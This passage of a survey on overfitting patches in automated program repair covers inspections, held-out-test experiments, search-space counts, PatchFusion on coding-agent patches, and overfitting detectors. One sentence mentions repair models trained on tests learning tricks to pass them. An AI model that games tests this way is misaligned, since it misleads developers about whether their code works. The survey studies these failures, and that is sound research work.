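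The Defects4J labels depend more on judgment, whether they mark a patch correct or incorrect. One researcher analysed each patch and compared it with the developers' fix, which the researchers assumed to be right. The analyst then discussed the patch with a second researcher, and the two agreed on a label and wrote a short explanation. If they disagreed or had doubts, they chose "unknown". Each patch took between a few minutes and several hours, and all 84 took more than ten full working days. The researchers rated 21 patches as hard to assess or beyond their expertise.

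This procedure has weaknesses, which Martinez and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The second researcher heard the first one's conclusion before forming a view, so there are no independent labels for measuring agreement. The team also built all three tools, although that would more likely have made the inspectors lenient than harsh. The main finding holds despite these weaknesses. Even if all 12 undecided patches were correct, the share of correct patches would rise from 13% to 27%, and nearly three-quarters would still be wrong.

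The results also depend on the standard of correctness. In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues argue that comparison with the developers' patch is probably too strict, since there are endless ways to fix a defect. Requiring identical text would certainly be too strict. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in code from the developers' version. Both inspections, however, accepted any patch with behaviour equivalent to the developers' patch.

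A patch is harder to judge when it behaves differently from the developers' fix only where the difference has no practical effect. The retrospective's example is openldap, a directory server that attackers could disable by sending requests with very large tags (numbers that identify the type of request). GenProg deleted the faulty loop that handled large tags, and this deletion limits tags to 127. The developers kept the loop and removed some unneeded assertions from it. Since openldap defines only 30 tags, the two versions behave identically in practice. Whether GenProg's patch is correct depends on whether the limit matters to anyone, and an inspector who knows openldap well may answer differently from one who compares the code. There is much less room for disagreement about the gzip and libtiff patches, which fail on ordinary files or expose users to attack.

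People can also read a wrong patch without noticing the error if nobody asks them whether it is correct. Before 2015, other researchers gave developers a set of GenProg patches and asked them questions about maintaining the code. Qi and colleagues found no indication in the published account that any participant thought the patches were incorrect.

### Deletion patches as stopgaps and hints

The GenProg team cooperated with the inspection at least in part. Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, commented on drafts, and by the time the paper went to press the harness no longer accepted PHP patches that crashed. Ten years later, the conference that published the paper gave Qi and colleagues a talk slot reserved for its most influential papers. The retrospective by Le Goues and colleagues from the same year does not mention the inspection or Kali in its text, but it defends deletion patches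 for certain uses.

First, a patch that deletes functionality can serve as an emergency measure. In a 2012 case study, the team simulated a web server whose version of PHP had a security hole in its text-replacement function. GenProg closed the hole with a patch that also stopped the function from replacing single characters. When the team replayed 12,000 past PHP requests, the share of responses that differed by even one byte was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If a vulnerability is severe and no human operator is available, this trade may well be worthwhile. However, the result depends on what that server's users happened to request, and a site that relies on single-character replacement would break immediately.

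The second use is to help a developer find the fault. Qi and colleagues also make this argument, and their classification of Kali's patches somewhat supports it. Of the 24 defects for which Kali found only wrong patches, 13 had a patch that changed the same line as the developers' fix. Five more had a patch in the same function as the fix, between 10 and 119 lines away, and another five had a patch in a different function, where the two functions depended on each other. Only one patch seemed to offer no useful information. They preferred Kali to GenProg for this purpose because a plain deletion is easier to read than a complicated set of edits with the same effect.

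Ginelli and colleagues extended the idea to faults in the tests. They analysed nearly 2,000 failed builds from 674 Java projects and concluded that removing code is often not enough to fix a bug, but that a removal that makes the tests pass can alert developers to a weak or outdated test. For example, if a developer changes a feature but forgets to update its test, the test fails, and jKali makes it pass by removing the new code. The patch is useless as a fix because it undoes the developer's work, but it helps the developer find the test that needs changing.

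A patch can point to the right line without helping a developer fix the bug. Le Goues and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which developers who saw a correct suggested patch were far more likely to fix the bug than those who had only the tests. Developers who saw an overfitting patch were less likely to fix it than those who had only the tests, though this effect was smaller than the benefit of a correct patch. These results suggest that a tool's suggestions help overall only if enough of them are correct. Kali produced a correct patch for only 3 of the 27 defects it appeared to repair.

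## Controlled experiments on classical repair tools

Inspections showed that most published patches were wrong, but they revealed little about what makes a patch better or worse. To learn that, researchers have to vary one condition at a time, such as the number of tests, and score the patches without relying on a reader's judgment. Several teams did this between 2015 and 2020, mostly with held-out tests. Another experiment counted the wrong patches that a tool could have returned.

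### Student programs with two test suites

Smith and colleagues needed many faulty programs that each had two good test suites, one to guide the repair and one to hold out. They found them in an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis, which had kept every version its students submitted. About 200 students had written six small programs, such as one that returns the median of three numbers. The instructor's solutions are 13 to 24 lines long. The researchers collected 998 faulty versions, each of which passed at least one test and failed at least one in the same suite.

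The instructor wrote one test suite from the assignment's text, by dividing the possible inputs into kinds and choosing one of each. The researchers produced the other with KLEE, a program that analyses code and generates inputs to exercise its branches. They ran KLEE on the instructor's solution, so the expected results came from a working program. Each suite has 6 to 10 tests per assignment.

In the main experiment, the instructor's tests guided GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair), and the KLEE tests were held out. Of the 998 versions, 778 failed some but not all of the instructor's tests. For each of these, the researchers ran the tools with the full suite and with random samples of 25%, 50% and 75% of it, which made 3,112 scenarios. Each tool tried each scenario 20 times with different random seeds, for 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg found a plausible patch in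 26% of its attempts and TrpAutoRepair in 31%.

These plausible patches often failed held-out tests:

| Tool | Held-out tests passed, median patch | Held-out tests passed, mean |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| TrpAutoRepair | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| AE | 50.0% | 64.2% |

With suites this small, a score of 75% means a patch failed about two of eight tests. AE always produces the same patch for a given program, so the researchers left it out of the experiments that relied on repeated runs.

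### Coverage, starting quality and the author of the tests

Both tools produced better patches when they had a larger share of the instructor's tests. The trend was statistically clear, but Smith and colleagues found no strong linear relationship in this or any of their other comparisons. They used the number of tests as a stand-in for coverage and did not measure which code the tests executed.

The effect of a repair also depended on the quality of the faulty program, because a program that already passes most of its tests has more working behaviour to lose. The more tests a program passed before repair, the worse the effect of TrpAutoRepair's patches on its held-out test score, and many nearly correct programs ended up worse. GenProg showed a slight opposite trend. Its patches tended to break more held-out tests than they fixed when the program had passed fewer than 75% of its tests, and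 above that point the average gain was close to zero. Smith and colleagues conclude that both tools help poor programs and risk harming good ones, which fits TrpAutoRepair's trend better than GenProg's. But neither tool reliably improved nearly correct programs, which are the usual candidates for repair in maintained software.

The source of the tests had the largest effect. Patches did much worse when the researchers used the KLEE tests to guide the repair and the instructor's tests to evaluate it than when they did the reverse.

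One student's median function shows how this happened. It returned no answer when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second, but otherwise it worked. GenProg, guided by the KLEE tests, produced a function that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six KLEE tests, with inputs 2, 0 and 1, has a second number smaller than the first, and its third number is the median. The patched function passes all six tests, but it gives 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8. It fails two of the instructor's seven tests, whereas the student's version failed one.

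With another random seed, GenProg added a final line that returns the third number if no earlier condition applies. This patch is correct for every input, because by that point the function has ruled out the other two numbers. Smith and colleagues criticise the checks for equal numbers that the patch leaves in place, but these checks do no harm, since any value that appears twice among three numbers is the median. GenProg had produced a correct patch and a harmful one for the same bug using the same tests, and both patches passed the KLEE tests.

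### Smaller patches, majority votes and student programmers

GenProg's developers had argued that its final step, which removes unnecessary edits, reduces overfitting because a smaller change has less room to treat the tested inputs specially. Smith and colleagues compared GenProg's patches before and after this step and found no detectable difference in how many tests they passed. This is less surprising given the inspections, in which many of the worst patches amounted to a single deletion.

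The researchers also tried to use the tools' randomness to improve the repairs. If separate runs produce patches that are wrong on different inputs, a majority vote among them should usually give the right output. For each case in which at least three of the 20 runs had produced a patch, they ran all the patched versions on every input and used the most common answer. Voting barely helped because the patches had too many mistakes in common. GenProg's combined programs were no better than its individual patches. TrpAutoRepair's improved only when the weaker KLEE tests had guided the repair, and even then the gain was negligible.

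Finally, the researchers compared the tools with the students, using each student's last submission as the human repair. The students had the written requirements and could submit as often as they liked before the deadline. After each submission, a grading program told them how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, but not which ones. Their final programs often failed KLEE tests too. The difference between the students and either tool was not statistically significant, although the students' results varied more.

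Smith and colleagues describe this as overfitting by novices. But the students had never seen the tests, so they could hardly have tailored their code to particular inputs. Some of their failures may be ordinary mistakes that the instructor's tests missed. The students were also in their first programming course, so the comparison does not show that the tools perform as well as professional developers.

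### Synthesis-based tools

Tools that solve for a patch analyse the program instead of editing it at random, which might have kept them from overfitting. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, tested this with Angelix, its predecessor SemFix and two modified versions of Angelix. In the modified versions, a general-purpose synthesis engine, either CVC4 or Enumerative, writes the new expression.

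Le and colleagues used 315 of the student programs and about 650 faulty programs from Codeflaws, a collection of entries to online programming contests. Codeflaws also has two test suites per program. They used the contestants' tests to guide the repair and the organisers' tests to evaluate it. They counted a patch as overfitting if it failed even one held-out test, so their figures are not directly comparable with the average scores above.

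| Tool | Overfitting patches, student programs | Overfitting patches, contest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 61 of 81 (75%) | 44 of 81 (54%) |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 57 of 71 (80%) | 76 of 91 (84%) |
| Angelix with Enumerative | 48 of 59 (81%) | 80 of 92 (87%) |
| SemFix | 86 of 99 (87%) | 38 of 56 (68%) |

All four tools overfitted more often than not. Angelix may have done better than its two modified versions because it keeps as much of the original expression as it can, whereas the engines in those versions ignore it. Even buggy code contains information about what the programmer meant. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because SemFix doesn't try to stay close to the original either, and it did better than both modified versions on the contest programs.

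Le and colleagues also varied the number of tests and report that this made little difference. On the student programs, 84% of Angelix's patches overfitted when it had a quarter of the tests, 79% when it had three-quarters and 75% when it had them all. They suggest that synthesis-based tools may therefore be safer than GenProg and similar tools when the tests are poor.

The evidence for this suggestion is thin. A tool whose patches are wrong 84% of the time is not safe, even if more tests would barely improve it. On the contest programs, the rates were also lower in the main experiment, which used all the tests, than in the experiment that used three-quarters of them. Angelix's rate was 54% rather than 79%, and SemFix's was 68% rather than 89%. These were separate experiments, so something other than the number of tests may explain part of the gap. But the contestants' suites average only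 three tests, so leaving one out could easily remove the test that matters.

Adding a single test helped Angelix repair one student's median program. From the first test, with inputs 6, 2 and 8, Angelix inferred that two of the program's conditions had to be false. Its patch met this requirement but failed on 8, 2 and 6. When the researchers added those inputs as a second test, Angelix inferred that one of the conditions had to be true for them and found a patch that passed every held-out test. On a program for finding the smallest of several numbers, however, Angelix overfitted even with all of the instructor's tests.

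Angelix and SemFix did about equally well with the instructor's tests and with tests generated by KLEE. But with CVC4 or Enumerative, the share of overfitting patches rose from about 80% with the instructor's tests to about 95% with KLEE's.

### Real bugs in Java projects

Results from 20-line programs may not hold for software with thousands of files. In 2020, Motwani, Soto and colleagues applied the held-out method to 357 bugs from five Java projects in Defects4J (*Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*). They ran Java versions of GenProg, TrpAutoRepair and PAR, along with SimFix, a newer tool that adapts similar code from the same project using patterns from human patches. At least one tool produced a patch for 106 of the bugs.

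The projects had only one test suite each, so the researchers generated a second with EvoSuite, taking the expected results from the developers' fixed versions. They merged the tests from ten half-hour runs per bug and later added more generated tests and some handwritten ones. Then they kept only the bugs whose new suite executed every statement in the methods the developers changed and at least 80% of the statements in each changed class. This left 71 bugs, with an average of about 1,200 held-out tests each.

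For each patched bug, the researchers also compared the program's score before and after the repair. If a tool produced several patches for a bug, they used the best one.

| Tool | Patches that failed at least one held-out test | Bugs where the best patch raised the score | Bugs where it lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 75.7% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| PAR | 86.2% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| SimFix | 53.9% | 45.8% | 16.7% |
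| TrpAutoRepair | 80.5% | 32.3% | 41.9% |

On average, 74% of the patches failed at least one held-out test, which agrees with the results on small programs. The patched Java programs passed about 96% of their held-out tests, compared with around 70% for the student programs, but the unpatched Java programs already passed 98.3% because most of the tests exercise code unrelated to the bug. Across all four tools, the best patch lowered the score in 39 of 137 cases and left it unchanged in another 50.

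The two experiments also agree that human-written tests lead to better patches than generated ones, at least for GenProg and TrpAutoRepair. In the Java experiment, both tools produced better patches with the developers' tests than with EvoSuite's. In the student programs, according to Motwani and colleagues' summary, patches passed about 80% of held-out tests when the tools used human-written tests and about 50% when they used generated ones. That earlier experiment had a weakness, however, because a tool did not patch exactly the same programs with both suites. The Java experiment compared only bugs that a tool had patched with both, which left 12 for GenProg and 13 for TrpAutoRepair. PAR did better with EvoSuite's tests, but on only two bugs.

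The experiments agree less on coverage. Motwani and colleagues ran the tools with many subsets of the developers' test suites and measured which statements the tests executed. For GenProg, each extra test raised a patch's score by about 0.02 percentage points, and each extra percentage point of coverage lowered it by the same amount. Both effects are too small to matter in practice. One possible explanation is that a test can execute a statement without checking what it does. Another is that scores were already near 96%, which left little room for improvement.

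The 74% figure could be too high or too low. Held-out tests can reject a correct patch because their expected results record whatever the developers' version does, and a patch can differ from that version harmlessly. Motwani and colleagues write that this never happens, though they acknowledge elsewhere that the method favours patches that behave like the developers' own. A wrong patch can also pass every held-out test, as many of Nopol's did in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

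### Counting the wrong patches within a tool's reach

Held-out tests check the patches that a tool returns. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) also counted the plausible patches that a tool passes over or never reaches because it stops at the first one. They studied two of their own tools, SPR and Prophet, which search the same set of patches in different orders.

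Both tools rank the program's statements by how closely the failing tests involve them and work on the first 200. They can:

- tighten or loosen an existing condition, or make a statement conditional;
- insert a conditional exit from a loop or function, or a jump to another place;
- initialise a block of memory;
- replace a variable, constant or function call, or copy another statement and alter it.

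A new condition checks either that a variable equals a constant or that it differs from one. The constants are values the variable took during the failing test. To save time, the tools first find which outcomes of the condition would make the tests pass, then look for a condition that produces them, much as Nopol does.

Long and Rinard's experiment used the 69 defects in GenProg's benchmark, leaving out its 36 deliberate changes in functionality. For each defect, they built 16 search spaces by combining three settings. The tools could consider 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 statements. Conditions could be simple or could also include "less than", "greater than" and comparisons between two variables. Replacement values could be simple or could also include short expressions, such as the sum of two variables.

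For 45 of the 69 defects, none of the 16 spaces contained a correct patch. For the other 24, the researchers ran both tools on every space, a total of 768 runs of up to 12 hours each. They let the tools continue after finding the first plausible patch and recorded all the later ones.

Correct patches were rare even for these 24 defects. Most defects had no more than one correct patch in any search space, and none had more than four. Wrong plausible patches were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common. The exception was php, whose suite of 8,471 tests is more than ten times the size of any other in the benchmark. Wrong plausible patches for php outnumbered correct ones only by tens to one, and for three php defects every plausible patch was correct.

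With its standard settings, Prophet found 285 plausible patches for the php defects, of which 18 were correct. For the other programs it found 2,564, of which 7 were correct. A plausible patch picked at random would therefore be correct about 6% of the time for php and 0.3% of the time for the other programs. These counts measure the quantity that the selection formula estimates.

The comparison with php fits what the theory predicts when fewer wrong candidates pass, but it is not a controlled test of suite size because php differs from the other programs in many ways. All the correct patches in the study were small and matched the developers' own, so the researchers could easily tell them apart from the rest.

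### Why richer search spaces gave fewer correct repairs

Since most defects had no correct patch in any space, the obvious improvement was to let the tools write more kinds of patches. With every extension switched on, the number of defects with a correct patch somewhere in the space rose from 19 to 24. But Prophet's results got worse:

| Prophet's search space | Defects with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch found first | Wrong plausible patch found first | No plausible patch within 12 hours |
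|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 statements (standard) | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 statements, richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| 2,000 statements, all extensions | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The last three columns cover only the defects counted in the first column. SPR's correct repairs also fell, from 11 with the standard search space to 7 with the largest.

Long and Rinard give two reasons, and the middle rows of the table separate them fairly well. Richer conditions gave Prophet more ways to write a condition that fits the tests by accident, and in four more cases it reached such a patch before the correct one. The richer conditions did not make Prophet run out of time on any of the 19 defects. Outside php, the plausible patches it found rose from 2,564 to 10,968, while the correct ones fell from 7 to 6. Padhi and colleagues later proved a related result for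 program synthesis.

The main drawback of considering 2,000 statements was the extra time. Prophet had to test many more candidate patches, and for four defects it found no patch in 12 hours even though its search space contained a correct one. Weak tests slow the search further, because the tool has to run the whole suite on each wrong patch that passes, whereas a stronger suite could reject the patch at the first failing test.

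Shrinking the search space does not solve the problem either. When the space covered only 100 statements, it no longer contained correct patches for three of the 19 defects, and Prophet found 12 correct repairs instead of 15. The best size depends on how well the tool can identify good patches before testing them.

### Ranking patches with information from outside the tests

SPR and Prophet differ only in this ranking. SPR uses hand-written rules. For example, it tries changes to existing conditions first and leaves most insertions until later. Prophet learns its ranking from correct human patches. It records how each patch changed the program and how the values the patch used appear in the surrounding code. It then fits a statistical model to these features, uses it to estimate how likely each new candidate is to be correct, and tests the most likely candidates first.

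With the standard space, the first plausible patch was correct for 15 of the 19 defects that had a correct patch in that space, compared with 11 for SPR. Wrong patches heavily outnumbered correct ones, so both results are far better than chance.

To measure how much the ranking helped, Long and Rinard considered a developer who reads up to ten plausible patches per defect and stops at the first correct one. Outside php, the developer would read 45 patches in Prophet's order and find correct ones for 5 defects, compared with about 76 patches and 2.1 defects on average in random order. For php, the developer would read 39 patches in Prophet's order and find correct ones for 11 defects, compared with about 49 patches and 10.4 defects in random order. The ranking therefore helped much more outside php, where the tests were weak.

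The figure of 15 out of 19 excludes the 50 defects for which the standard space contained no correct patch. Any patch that Prophet returns for those defects is wrong. A developer with a new bug doesn't know in advance which group it belongs to, so the chance that a patch from Prophet is correct may be much lower than 79%.

Long and Rinard conclude that repair tools need information from outside the test suite, and cite ClearView as another tool that uses it. ClearView watches a program during normal use and learns conditions that always hold. When an attack breaks one of these conditions, ClearView generates a patch that enforces it. In an evaluation on ten security holes in the Firefox browser, it closed nine and never needed more than three candidate patches for each. However, ClearView deals with a narrow class of errors in which restoring normal conditions is a sensible response, and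 for most bugs those conditions don't indicate the right fix.

### Drawing many patches from a language model

A language model can produce many candidate patches for one bug, but a developer still has to choose one. Stroebl and colleagues' results on repeated attempts at programming exercises suggest the same limit that Long and Rinard found in search spaces. The recent evidence of this limit in repair is less direct.

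In *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose among patches without running any tests. They collected the patches that six coding agents had submitted for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The best agent had resolved 396 tasks, and 443 were resolved by at least one of the six. Picking a patch at random for each task would resolve about 388.

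More than three-quarters of randomly chosen agent patches pass the benchmark's hidden tests, whereas the classical tools SPR and Prophet had to search tens of thousands of candidates to find a handful of correct ones. If most of the agents' passing patches are also correct, choosing a correct one is much easier than it was for those tools.

Yang and colleagues built PatchFusion, a tool that groups candidate patches that change the same files in similar ways and picks a typical one. It can then rebuild that patch using only edits that appear in more than one candidate. PatchFusion resolved 426 of the 500 tasks. All six agents had failed to fix one bug in Django, a web framework. The fix needed changes in two places, and each change appeared in three of the candidates, but no candidate had both. PatchFusion combined them into a patch that passed.

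Yang and colleagues ignored test results partly because developers increasingly train repair models to pass the tests, so a method that relies on those tests would be vulnerable to any tricks the models have learned for passing them.

Agreement among candidates is another source of information from outside the tests, but it fails when the candidates share a mistake. Majority votes did not help GenProg for this reason. Le and colleagues saw the same problem when they had three synthesis engines vote on patches for nine real bugs. On one bug, Angelix's own engine produced the right patch, but the other two produced the same wrong patch and outvoted it. Language models that have learned from much the same code could also share mistakes.

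PatchFusion's results do not show whether wrong patches accumulate as a model draws more samples, because the SWE-bench Verified pool contains at most one patch from each of six systems rather than a growing number from one model. The experiment also counted a task as resolved if the patch passed the benchmark's tests, so a wrong patch that passed was counted as a success. The high success rate may not carry over to other pools. On 371 Java bugs from Defects4J, with ten language-model patches for each, PatchFusion ended up with a plausible patch for only 87.

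## Detecting overfitting by running the patched program

Long and Rinard concluded that repair tools need information from outside the test suite. One way to get it is to run the patched program on inputs that the suite does not include. Test generators can easily produce such inputs, but because of the oracle problem they cannot produce the correct outputs to compare against. A detection method therefore needs another way to recognise incorrect behaviour.

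The developers' own fix is the most informative substitute, because running it gives an expected result for any input. Researchers can use it to grade patches for old bugs, but it doesn't exist yet when a developer is working on a new bug. Wu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to label results that depend on the fix as retrospective auditing and to report them separately from results for methods that work on an open issue.

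| Method | What counts against a patch | Works on a new bug? |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing with ground truth | It behaves differently from the developers' fix | No |
| DiffTGen | It changes the program's behaviour, and an oracle rejects the new output | Only if a person acts as the oracle |
| Opad | It adds crashes or memory errors | Yes |
| PATCH-SIM | It changes passing runs too much, compared with a fixed limit or with failing runs | Yes |
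| UnsatGuided | It contradicts recorded behaviour of the faulty program | Yes |

### Testing against the developers' fix

Random testing with ground truth starts from the developers' fixed version of the program. EvoSuite and Randoop, another test generator for Java, generate tests from this version and record its behaviour as the expected result. Each test then runs three times on the fixed version, and any test that fails is discarded as unreliable. The remaining tests run on the patched program, and the patch is classified as overfitting if any of them fails.

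Besides producing a wrong output, the patched program can fail by throwing an exception (Java's signal for an error) where the fixed version throws none, or by not throwing one that it should. The method also counts it as a failure if the exception has a different type or comes from a different function, or if the run takes too long.

In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019) tried the method on 638 plausible patches that 14 repair tools had produced for 117 Defects4J bugs. Each patch came with a label from the researchers who originally assessed it. Ye and colleagues ran both generators 30 times per bug, which gave them about 4.5 million usable tests. Of the 381 patches labeled "overfitting", 274 (72%) failed at least one test.

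Generating the tests took more than 87% of the running time, so reusing existing tests can save much of it. Tests that other researchers published in 2015 for the same bugs caught 219 of the 381 patches.

The other 257 patches were labelled "correct". Of these, 160 had the same code as the developers' fix, and none of them failed a test. Of the remaining 97, 16 failed. Ye and colleagues examined these 16 and concluded that ten were wrong, and the researchers who had labelled those ten agreed.

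Four of these mistakes came from Martinez and colleagues' inspection of Defects4J patches, which had judged 11 patches correct, so at most seven of those 11 can be correct. Three of the four were Nopol patches that Yu and colleagues had already judged wrong after seeing generated tests fail. Martinez and Monperrus took part in all three studies, so the two later verdicts are not independent of each other.

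The other six alarms were false. Three arose because the developers' fix contained an optimisation or imperfection that a correct patch need not copy. Generated inputs also caused false alarms when they broke the program's preconditions, for example by passing a function a value it should never receive. Motwani and colleagues were therefore wrong to claim that such tests never reject a correct patch.

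Ye and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 6 out of 257, or 2.3%. But 160 of those 257 patches have the same code as the developers' fix, so they could hardly fail tests generated from it. Without them and the ten mislabelled patches, the rate is 6 out of 87, or about 7%. That figure is more useful for a tool that writes its own solutions instead of reproducing the developers' code.

Human graders can disagree about whether a patch is correct. Three tools produced the same patch for a bug in JFreeChart, a charting library. JFreeChart's developers had fixed the bug by resetting a stored minimum and maximum when the program copies a data series. The tools' patch instead recalculates these values elsewhere in the code. One tool's team called the patch correct, another called it overfitting and a third could not decide. A panel of outside developers called it overfitting. After Ye and colleagues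 discussed the patch by email with the second and third teams, they all agreed that it was correct.

### DiffTGen: looking for changes in behaviour

Most random inputs don't exercise the behaviour that a patch changes. *Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation* (Xin and Reiss, 2017) introduced DiffTGen, which generates inputs on which the faulty and patched programs behave differently. An oracle then checks whether the patched program behaves correctly on those inputs. If it doesn't, DiffTGen reports the patch as overfitting and turns the input into a test case. Developers can add this test to their suite, which prevents the repair tool from returning a similar patch.

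This comparison exposes the patch "return b − a" for the theory section's digit function, which returns a − b instead of the absolute difference. The patch changes the result for (7,4) from 3 to −3, and anyone who knows what the function is for will reject it. The patch that adds a special case for (3,5) is harder to catch because it changes the result for that input only, and the new result is right. Comparing the patched program with the faulty one doesn't reveal the 44 inputs left unrepaired, but comparing it with the developers' fix would.

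Xin and Reiss ran DiffTGen on 89 patches from four repair tools. They considered 79 likely to be overfitting, and DiffTGen produced tests that exposed 39 of the 79, or 49%. Wu and colleagues point out that no one had already proved the 79 patches wrong. The 40 without an exposing test therefore remain undecided.

DiffTGen can work on a new bug if a person supplies the correct output for the inputs it finds. In benchmark experiments, the developers' fix can supply that output instead. Ye and colleagues ran DiffTGen on their 381 patches labeled "overfitting", and it caught 143, about half as many as random testing did. They attribute the gap partly to exceptions, which DiffTGen misses because it compares only output values. Wu and colleagues add that the two methods differed in other ways, including the time each had to search for inputs (60 seconds per attempt for DiffTGen and 100 for EvoSuite),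 so we cannot tell from the counts which difference mattered most.

### Opad: watching for crashes and memory errors

Opad generates inputs by fuzz testing and monitors the patched program only for crashes and memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, so it doesn't need to know the correct output. The faulty program may fail on some of these inputs too, so one crash is not enough to reject a patch. *Filtering overfitted automatically-generated patches by using automated test generation*, Zhikhartsev's University of Waterloo thesis on the same approach, checks whether the patched program fails more than the faulty one.

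In its developers' evaluation, Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches, or 75%. But when they built it into the repair tool SPR, SPR correctly repaired only one more bug, according to Wu and colleagues. Rejecting a wrong patch leads to a repair only if the tool then finds a correct one, and for most of the defects that Long and Rinard studied, SPR's search space contained no correct patch. The rejections still help a developer who uses the tool, mostly by reducing the number of bad patches they see.

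Opad can also flag a patch for an error that the patch didn't introduce. Wu and colleagues mention a valid patch that triggered an older, unrelated memory error in the same program. The patch fixed the bug it was meant to fix, so whether Opad should reject it depends on how much a developer expects from a single repair.

The 75% does not carry over to Java. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, adapted Opad to count any new runtime exception as a warning and applied it to 110 wrong Java patches. It caught none of them with up to 20 generated tests per patch, and three with up to 50. Opad's developers designed it for C, where a program can corrupt its own memory. Java prevents most such errors, so a wrong patch has fewer ways to crash. In either language, Opad cannot detect a patch that makes a program skip its work without crashing.

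### PATCH-SIM: comparing runs before and after the patch

Xiong and colleagues' method can detect skipped work. It relies on two assumptions they call PATCH-SIM and TEST-SIM, though other researchers usually call the whole method PATCH-SIM. The PATCH-SIM assumption is that a correct patch changes the program's behaviour only a little on tests that already passed and much more on tests that failed. The TEST-SIM assumption is that two tests that run similarly on the faulty program probably both pass or both fail.

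One example is a JFreeChart bug that crashed the program when it drew a pie chart with no data set. jKali's patch makes the drawing function return immediately. The relevant tests all pass because they check only that no exception occurs. But one test that already passed used to draw a chart, and with the patch it draws nothing. A correct patch should have left that test's run almost unchanged.

To measure such changes, the method records the sequence of statements that each run executes. The distance between two sequences a and b is

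distance(a, b) = 1 − |LCS(a, b)| / max(|a|, |b|)

LCS stands for longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of statements that can be left in both runs after deleting statements from either. Identical runs have a distance of 0. If a run executes ten different statements before the patch and only the first two after it, the distance is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

The method takes the faulty program, its test suite and a patch, and works in four steps:

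1. Randoop generates tests from the faulty program for three minutes, and the method picks up to 20 that reach the patched code.
2. The method compares each generated test with the original tests, looking only at what happens inside the patched functions. It labels the new test "passing" or "failing" to match the nearest original one, and drops it if there is a tie.
3. It runs every test on the faulty program and on the patched one, and computes the distance between the two runs.
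4. It rejects the patch if the largest distance among the passing tests is at least 0.25, or at least as large as the average distance among the failing tests.

The method uses the largest distance for passing tests because a bad patch may damage the program's behavior on only a few of them. It uses the average for failing tests because a correct patch should change the program's behavior on all of them.

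The generated tests help when the original ones miss the damage a patch causes. In a text-replacement function from Commons Lang, a Java library, an empty entry in a list caused a crash. The developers made the function skip empty entries. Nopol's patch instead let the whole loop run only when a certain setting was true. That setting was true in every passing test and false in every failing one, so the patch barely changed the original passing runs. A new test with no empty entries and the setting at false would run normally on the faulty program, so it would resemble a passing test. The patch would stop the loop in that test and change the run sharply.

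Xiong and colleagues tested the method on 139 patches that earlier repair tools had produced for Defects4J bugs. It rejected 62 of the 110 wrong patches (56%) and none of the 29 correct ones. Without generated tests it still rejected 54, so most of the rejections came from comparing runs of the original tests. Separating passing tests from failing ones was important, because a filter that used only the average change across all original tests would have had to discard 43% of the correct patches to reject as many wrong ones.

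The method raised the share of correct patches in this collection from 21% to 38%, so most of the patches it let through were still wrong. Xiong and colleagues traced many of the misses to a lack of tests. In 21 cases, only one failing test and no passing test reached the patched code, which left the method with little to compare. In 27 cases, some of which overlap with those 21, Randoop failed to produce useful tests.

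PATCH-SIM rejected none of the 29 patches labeled correct, but with a sample this small, its true rejection rate for correct patches could still be as high as about 10%. The sample also used labels from the inspection by Martinez and colleagues, and the 29 patches appear to include four from that inspection that Ye and colleagues later showed to be wrong. If so, only 25 of the 29 were correct, and PATCH-SIM accepted four more wrong patches than its published results show.

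Xiong and colleagues also ran the method on 194 patches by the projects' own developers, and it rejected 16 of them (8%). All 16 had changed the order or choice of executed statements considerably. In ten of them the program's behaviour on the passing tests had hardly changed, for example because the patch called a different function that does the same job. A correct repair that also restructures code therefore looks suspicious to PATCH-SIM. Repair tools of the time made small edits and seldom ran into this problem, but a coding agent that rewrites a function might do so often. (A later reassessment on other tools' patches also found that PATCH-SIM rejected correct ones.)

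### UnsatGuided: adding generated tests during the repair

UnsatGuided, by Yu and colleagues, uses generated tests during Nopol's search for a patch, whereas the methods described so far judge a finished patch. Nopol first finds a patch using the developers' tests. EvoSuite then generates tests for the files this patch changes and records the faulty program's output as the expected result. UnsatGuided adds the new tests one at a time and reruns Nopol after each, with a time limit of twice what the first patch took. If Nopol still finds a patch, the test stays and the new patch replaces the old one. Otherwise UnsatGuided drops the test, because it either contradicts the other tests or slows Nopol down too much.

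UnsatGuided never uses the developers' fix, so it can work on bugs they haven't fixed yet. Yu and colleagues used the fix only to evaluate the results. They tested UnsatGuided on the 42 bugs that Nopol had patched, including the 26 whose patches had failed extra tests. They ran it up to 30 times per bug with different random seeds and averaged the results.

| Effect of UnsatGuided | Regressions | Incomplete fixing |
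|---|---|---|
| Original patches with the fault | 19 | 13 |
| Bugs where the fault became less severe | 16 | 2 |
| Bugs where it became more severe | 2 | 2 |

For six bugs, every run removed all the regressions that the tests could detect. Incomplete fixing barely changed overall, as the theory predicts.

UnsatGuided also often failed to remove misleading tests. For 17 of the 42 bugs, EvoSuite generated at least one test that asserted the faulty output as correct. UnsatGuided removed all such tests for only four bugs, and for those bugs Nopol's original patch already gave the right results on the tests' inputs. For the other 13 bugs, where the original patch still got some of these inputs wrong, UnsatGuided kept all or some of the misleading tests. It could therefore identify misleading tests mainly where the developers' tests already determined the right behaviour.

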